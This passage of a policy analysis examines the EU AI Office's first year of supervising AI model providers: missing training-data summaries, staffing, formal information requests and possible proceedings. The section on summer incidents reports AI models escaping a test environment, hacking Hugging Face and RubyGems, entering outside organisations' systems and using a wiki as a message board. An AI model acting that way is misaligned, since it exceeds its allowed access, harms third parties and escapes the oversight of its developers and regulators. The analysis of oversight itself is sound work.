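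Officials also asked about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said some developers had not answered informal questions about it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In the FAQ, the Commission describes the dialogues both as a way to assess compliance and as support for providers' own efforts. A company that asked for help with a weak safety test was therefore showing the weakness to the office that might later punish it.

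That may be one reason some companies said little. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an official wanted providers to do more to prepare. The official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even in the training-data summary the Act requires them to publish.

If company size were all that mattered, the enforcement game would predict the opposite. Large developers can expect to deal with the AI Office for many years, so they should care most about how it will treat them later. But they may have doubted that it would ever punish them. They also had more to lose by talking, because a detailed account of training data can help authors and publishers who want to sue. One official's remark cannot show which reason mattered more, or how many companies were holding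 back.

### The missing training-data summaries

The summaries are the best public measure of how providers behaved during the year, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions of their training data. Open-source providers such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published detailed templates. At the end of August 2026, Euractiv still described many developers' disclosures as sketchy or missing.

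Some of these developers may have been within the law. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and Digital Watch reports that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately. A developer could argue that its latest release was only an update to an older model.

The contrast with open-source providers suggests that commercial interest explains more than attitudes to the regulator do. A company that gives its model away loses little by describing the training data, and doing so may attract users. But if a company sells access to its model, it may fear that the description would help rivals and copyright claimants. The required summary went against such a company's commercial interests, and many companies did not complete it properly during a year in which the regulator relied on persuasion without penalties.

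Britain's data protection regulator got better results on a duty where compliance was similarly visible, when it threatened to name websites that did not correct their cookie banners. The AI Office might have achieved a similar effect in 2025 by publishing a list of providers without an adequate summary, which would not have required the power to fine. But a cookie banner is much easier to change than a policy of keeping training data secret.

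### How large is the AI Office?

In July 2026 a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave the European Parliament a similar figure for the safety unit, over 40 people. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

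Fewer people were available for enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Tech Policy Press it had about 35 and argued that the staff should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

The AI Office cannot independently check everything that providers tell it, because the work would take too long. After the 737 MAX crashes, American officials spent about 30 person-years reviewing that one aircraft. A review of that size would occupy the AI Office's entire 38-person safety team for more than nine months, and developers release new models faster than that. The comparison is rough, since the officials were examining a whole aircraft after two disasters.

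The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the AI Office by about a quarter. Funding depends on the EU's 2027 budget, so the new staff would miss both the first months of enforcement and the dialogue year, when companies were supposed to teach the regulator how their models work.

Others want the new capacity used to check providers' claims. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from the Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the means to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is good advice given the bank supervision evidence, in which examiners' training and experience mattered more than their number.

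The AI Office can also draw on the expertise of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September 2026, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. If ENISA shares its findings, the Office should learn more from these tests than from reading a provider's report.

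### Why dialogue continued after August

The European Commission told providers in the FAQ on its powers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because officials would still try dialogue before using their new powers.

This order of work is sensible for a small office. Officials cannot open a case over every vague answer, and a provider that treats each question as the start of litigation will send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. More dialogue can also mean closer surveillance, which was associated with lower risk at American banks and better-kept promises at American factories. But those supervisors inspected the banks and factories as well as meeting with them.

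However, by stressing continuity in its announcement, the Commission made the deadline look less important to companies still deciding whether to comply.

In a letter shortly before August, researchers and civil society groups tried to push the Commission the other way, urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

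The Commission also faced pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Because most leading AI developers are also American, the AI Office started enforcing the AI Act in conditions that resemble Parker's compliance trap, in which a regulator that acts firmly risks losing political support.

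### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In his reading, the AI Office expected companies to have spent the year checking whether their models fell under the rules, drafting their documentation and appointing a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

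The AI Office therefore did not give companies a new period to get started. This is some evidence against the fear that a grace period continues under another name.

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone, so most recipients probably received those, and a smaller group of leading developers received questions about security.

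The security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These areas require the most judgement from officials. For example, a provider can truthfully say that it gives evaluators access even if they get only a few days and cannot see the model's internal workings.

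The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

A request for information is the mildest formal step available. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request before it risks a fine. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report, describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

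### Escalation or a reward for access?

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the request to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Cornelißen likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

Supporters of responsive regulation can read this as their theory in practice. The AI Office asked informally first, got answers from some companies and then used its legal powers on the others. Demanding documents it already had would have wasted the time of a few dozen officials. Companies also learned that cooperation spares them some paperwork, which gives them a reason to cooperate next time.

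A sceptic could conclude from the same facts that officials reward access. A company in regular contact with them avoided a legal demand, although nobody outside could check whether it had told them anything useful. The largest developers can most easily afford staff in Brussels for this. The reward may weaken the scrutiny that makes companies keep their promises, as with the American factories that faced fewer inspections after disclosing violations.

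The companies to which the AI Office did not send a formal request also had less legal reason to be candid, even if they had been spared because of their candour. Article 101 allows fines for misleading answers to a formal request, but it doesn't mention misleading remarks in an informal dialogue. If two companies gave the AI Office the same false account of their security, only the one that had received a formal request would risk a fine for the answer itself.

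The escalation reading is much better supported for copyright than for security. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a summary, so they can at least partly check the AI Office's reason for writing to it. They cannot see how close a dialogue was, and because the Commission did not identify the recipients at first, they also could not compare the companies it questioned with those it left out.

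The later treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether close contact protects a company. In early September the Commission said it was in close contact with both but would not say whether they had received formal requests. A month later, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that both had received them, as had several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

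Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October. If that is right, the AI Office moved from voluntary cooperation to formal demands within about three months of the companies' first public disclosures.

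So dialogue did not protect these two companies permanently. But their models had attacked other organisations and made headlines around the world, and almost any regulator would have had to respond. The more revealing cases would be companies that gave equally thin informal answers but whose failures never became public, and outsiders would not know if the AI Office had chosen not to act against any of them.

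### What did the AI Office know about the summer incidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) became public in September. One of these, an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, had happened in May.

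The AI Office had spent a year discussing how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control over a model, so the incidents are a test of that dialogue. It is reasonable to ask whether officials knew how companies contained models under test and how soon they heard when containment failed, though it would be unfair to expect meetings to have prevented the incidents.

| Incident | When it became public | What is known about notice to the Commission |
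|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly notified the EU, but the date is unclear |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | July 2026 | Not established |
| OpenAI's agents use a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | 5 September 2026 | OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission withheld the date |
| OpenAI's agents attack RubyGems in May | 11 September 2026 | Not established |

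Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This does not settle whether the Commission heard about the hack before the public did, because OpenAI could have sent the notification after publishing its blog post. In that case, officials could have learned of the hack from the blog even though the company did notify the EU. Only the date of the notification could show whether the reporting system worked as an early warning.

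The Commission has been reluctant to give such dates. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the Austrian wiki, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Cornelißen, who cites The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

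If OpenAI reported promptly, publishing the date would have cleared the company and shown that the AI Office was well informed. If it reported late, the Commission may have withheld the date because it was considering a case. Neither possibility is much evidence of what officials had learned in the dialogues.

The AI Office's later questions give a better indication. Constantin reports that on 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel advising the Office that the Office had asked in its first requests, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked for more information about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor,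 according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises.

These are basic questions for a regulator to ask 15 months after the dialogues began. The simplest explanation is that officials did not have complete answers, even from two companies with which they were in close contact. But lawyers also ask questions they already know the answer to, to get a formal reply they can later use as evidence. The question about containment may have been of this kind. The question about the number of incidents is harder to explain that way, because officials would not have needed to ask repeatedly for a count they already had.

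The RubyGems attack could be the incident that most weakens the case for dialogue, because it happened in May, while the dialogues were under way. Outside researchers published it four months later. If OpenAI told the AI Office before then, the dialogue gave officials information that the public lacked. If OpenAI knew about the attack and didn't tell the office, a year of friendly contact had not made the company candid about an important matter. OpenAI may also not have known what its agents had done, which would suggest poor monitoring rather than concealment.

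The dialogue bears a limited but worrying resemblance to the 737 MAX case, in which the regulator relied on Boeing to tell it what mattered. An AI regulator may learn how a provider describes its safeguards without learning whether they work.

### From warnings to a possible case

On 11 September 2026, the day the RubyGems attack became public, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand safeguards and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall when discussing particular incidents.

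The warning was probably more useful as a signal that the Act was in force than as a threat, because companies know how disruptive a recall would be and have reason to doubt that the AI Office would order one. Evaluations and moderate fines are more believable threats, but by September the AI Office had not publicly used either.

On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation, although the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

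By December the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc reports that the proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' answers, a spokesperson said.

A case over the summer incidents would face a legal obstacle because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' July incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this may put the incidents outside the Act's scope. If they are right, the AI Office spent a year discussing risk management with companies whose most dangerous activity was partly outside its authority.

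The Commission has some possible answers. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real systems, though nobody intended them to. The exclusion would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident as a flagship. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources also argue the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

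This uncertainty makes any further delay harder to interpret. If the Commission takes several more months, it may fear the companies or Washington, or it may be making sure it does not lose its first case on a point of law. A defeat could free every provider's internal testing from supervision until legislators changed the Act.

### Did the 2026 amendment make enforcement optional?

Legislators were revising the AI Act while the dialogues were under way. An early draft from the EU's member states would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next draft only allowed it to do so.

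The apparent retreat concerned the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, not the rules for the models themselves, which were the focus of the dialogue year. It also appeared in a negotiating draft, which cannot establish what the final amendment requires.

Under the Act, the Commission has always had discretion over enforcement for models. It "may" request information, evaluate a model, demand corrective measures and impose fines. The 2026 amendment therefore does not explain why the AI Office had opened no case against a model provider by early December.

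A duty to open proceedings would have made leniency harder, because a company or campaign group could have asked a court to enforce the duty. But it would also have had drawbacks for an office with about 36 people in its enforcement unit. Officials who must open a case whenever they suspect a breach may avoid asking questions that could make them suspect one, and companies would have even less reason to confide in them. Discretion suits responsive regulation better, but it makes it more important that outsiders can see how officials use it.

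The same draft distinguished "simple requests" from other requests. A provider would not have to answer a simple request, but could be fined if its answer distorted the facts. The August requests to model providers used the same label. Euractiv reported that a second request would come before any fine for not answering, which suggests that the AI Office was following a similar two-stage approach.

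### How the record fits the three positions

The speed of the first requests gives some support to the case for cooperating before punishing. The AI Office used its powers within three weeks, having prepared its questions during the dialogue year. France's data protection authority, which provided the clearest earlier example of tolerance that ended on time, sent its first notices nearly two months after its cookie deadline. The AI Office's copyright requests also followed the theory closely, since they went to companies that had ignored a public duty or an informal question.

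The hacking incidents may have made the AI Office act faster, so the dialogue may not fully explain its speed. The incidents are less likely to explain the copyright requests, which had nothing to do with hacking.

The theory explains less well what companies did before August. If the prospect of later penalties had been enough, more large developers would have published proper summaries and fewer would have hesitated to share information. The official complained in March, when the powers were little more than four months away.

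The companies that the AI Office spared in August and the lack of any formal case by early December are not yet strong evidence that dialogue breeds leniency, as critics expect. France imposed its first large GDPR fine, on Google, almost eight months after the regulation began to apply, and the AI Office would reach the same point only at the end of March 2027. A full case against a model provider also requires preliminary findings and time for a reply. In the earlier calculation of how companies judge a regulator, a few months without a fine are much less damaging when the regulator has publicly announced requests.

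Nothing in the public record comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, demanded more, and then asked further questions. A captured regulator could have taken an easier course, such as accepting the documents or relying on the research exclusion. But the AI Office acted under intense public attention, so its conduct here is a poor guide to how it treats companies that don't attract such attention.

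The view that the terms of the dialogue matter most fits the record best, though partly because it predicts less than the others. Legislators postponed other parts of the Act but kept the dialogue's fixed end date, and the AI Office acted soon after that date passed. Where companies' conduct was visible, as with the training-data summaries, outsiders can see who fell short and why the AI Office wrote to them. But even a well-informed outsider cannot tell good supervision from favouritism in the secret parts of the dialogue, such as those on security.

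Outside scrutiny also came late. The Commission appointed its scientific panel of 60 experts and an advisory forum on 1 June 2026, ten months into the dialogue year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can, by a simple majority, formally alert the AI Office to a risk, which allows the Office to use its powers. The panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they can see more than the public can. But unlike the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, they do not take part in negotiations with a provider or sue when the AI Office fails to act.

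The AI Office has since added other sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a lead scientific adviser for testing. These could matter more than additional meetings, since Boeing engineers' early worries about the 737 MAX did not reach the regulator. A whistleblower at an AI developer could tell officials about an incident the company's representatives had left out, and officials could compare the two accounts.
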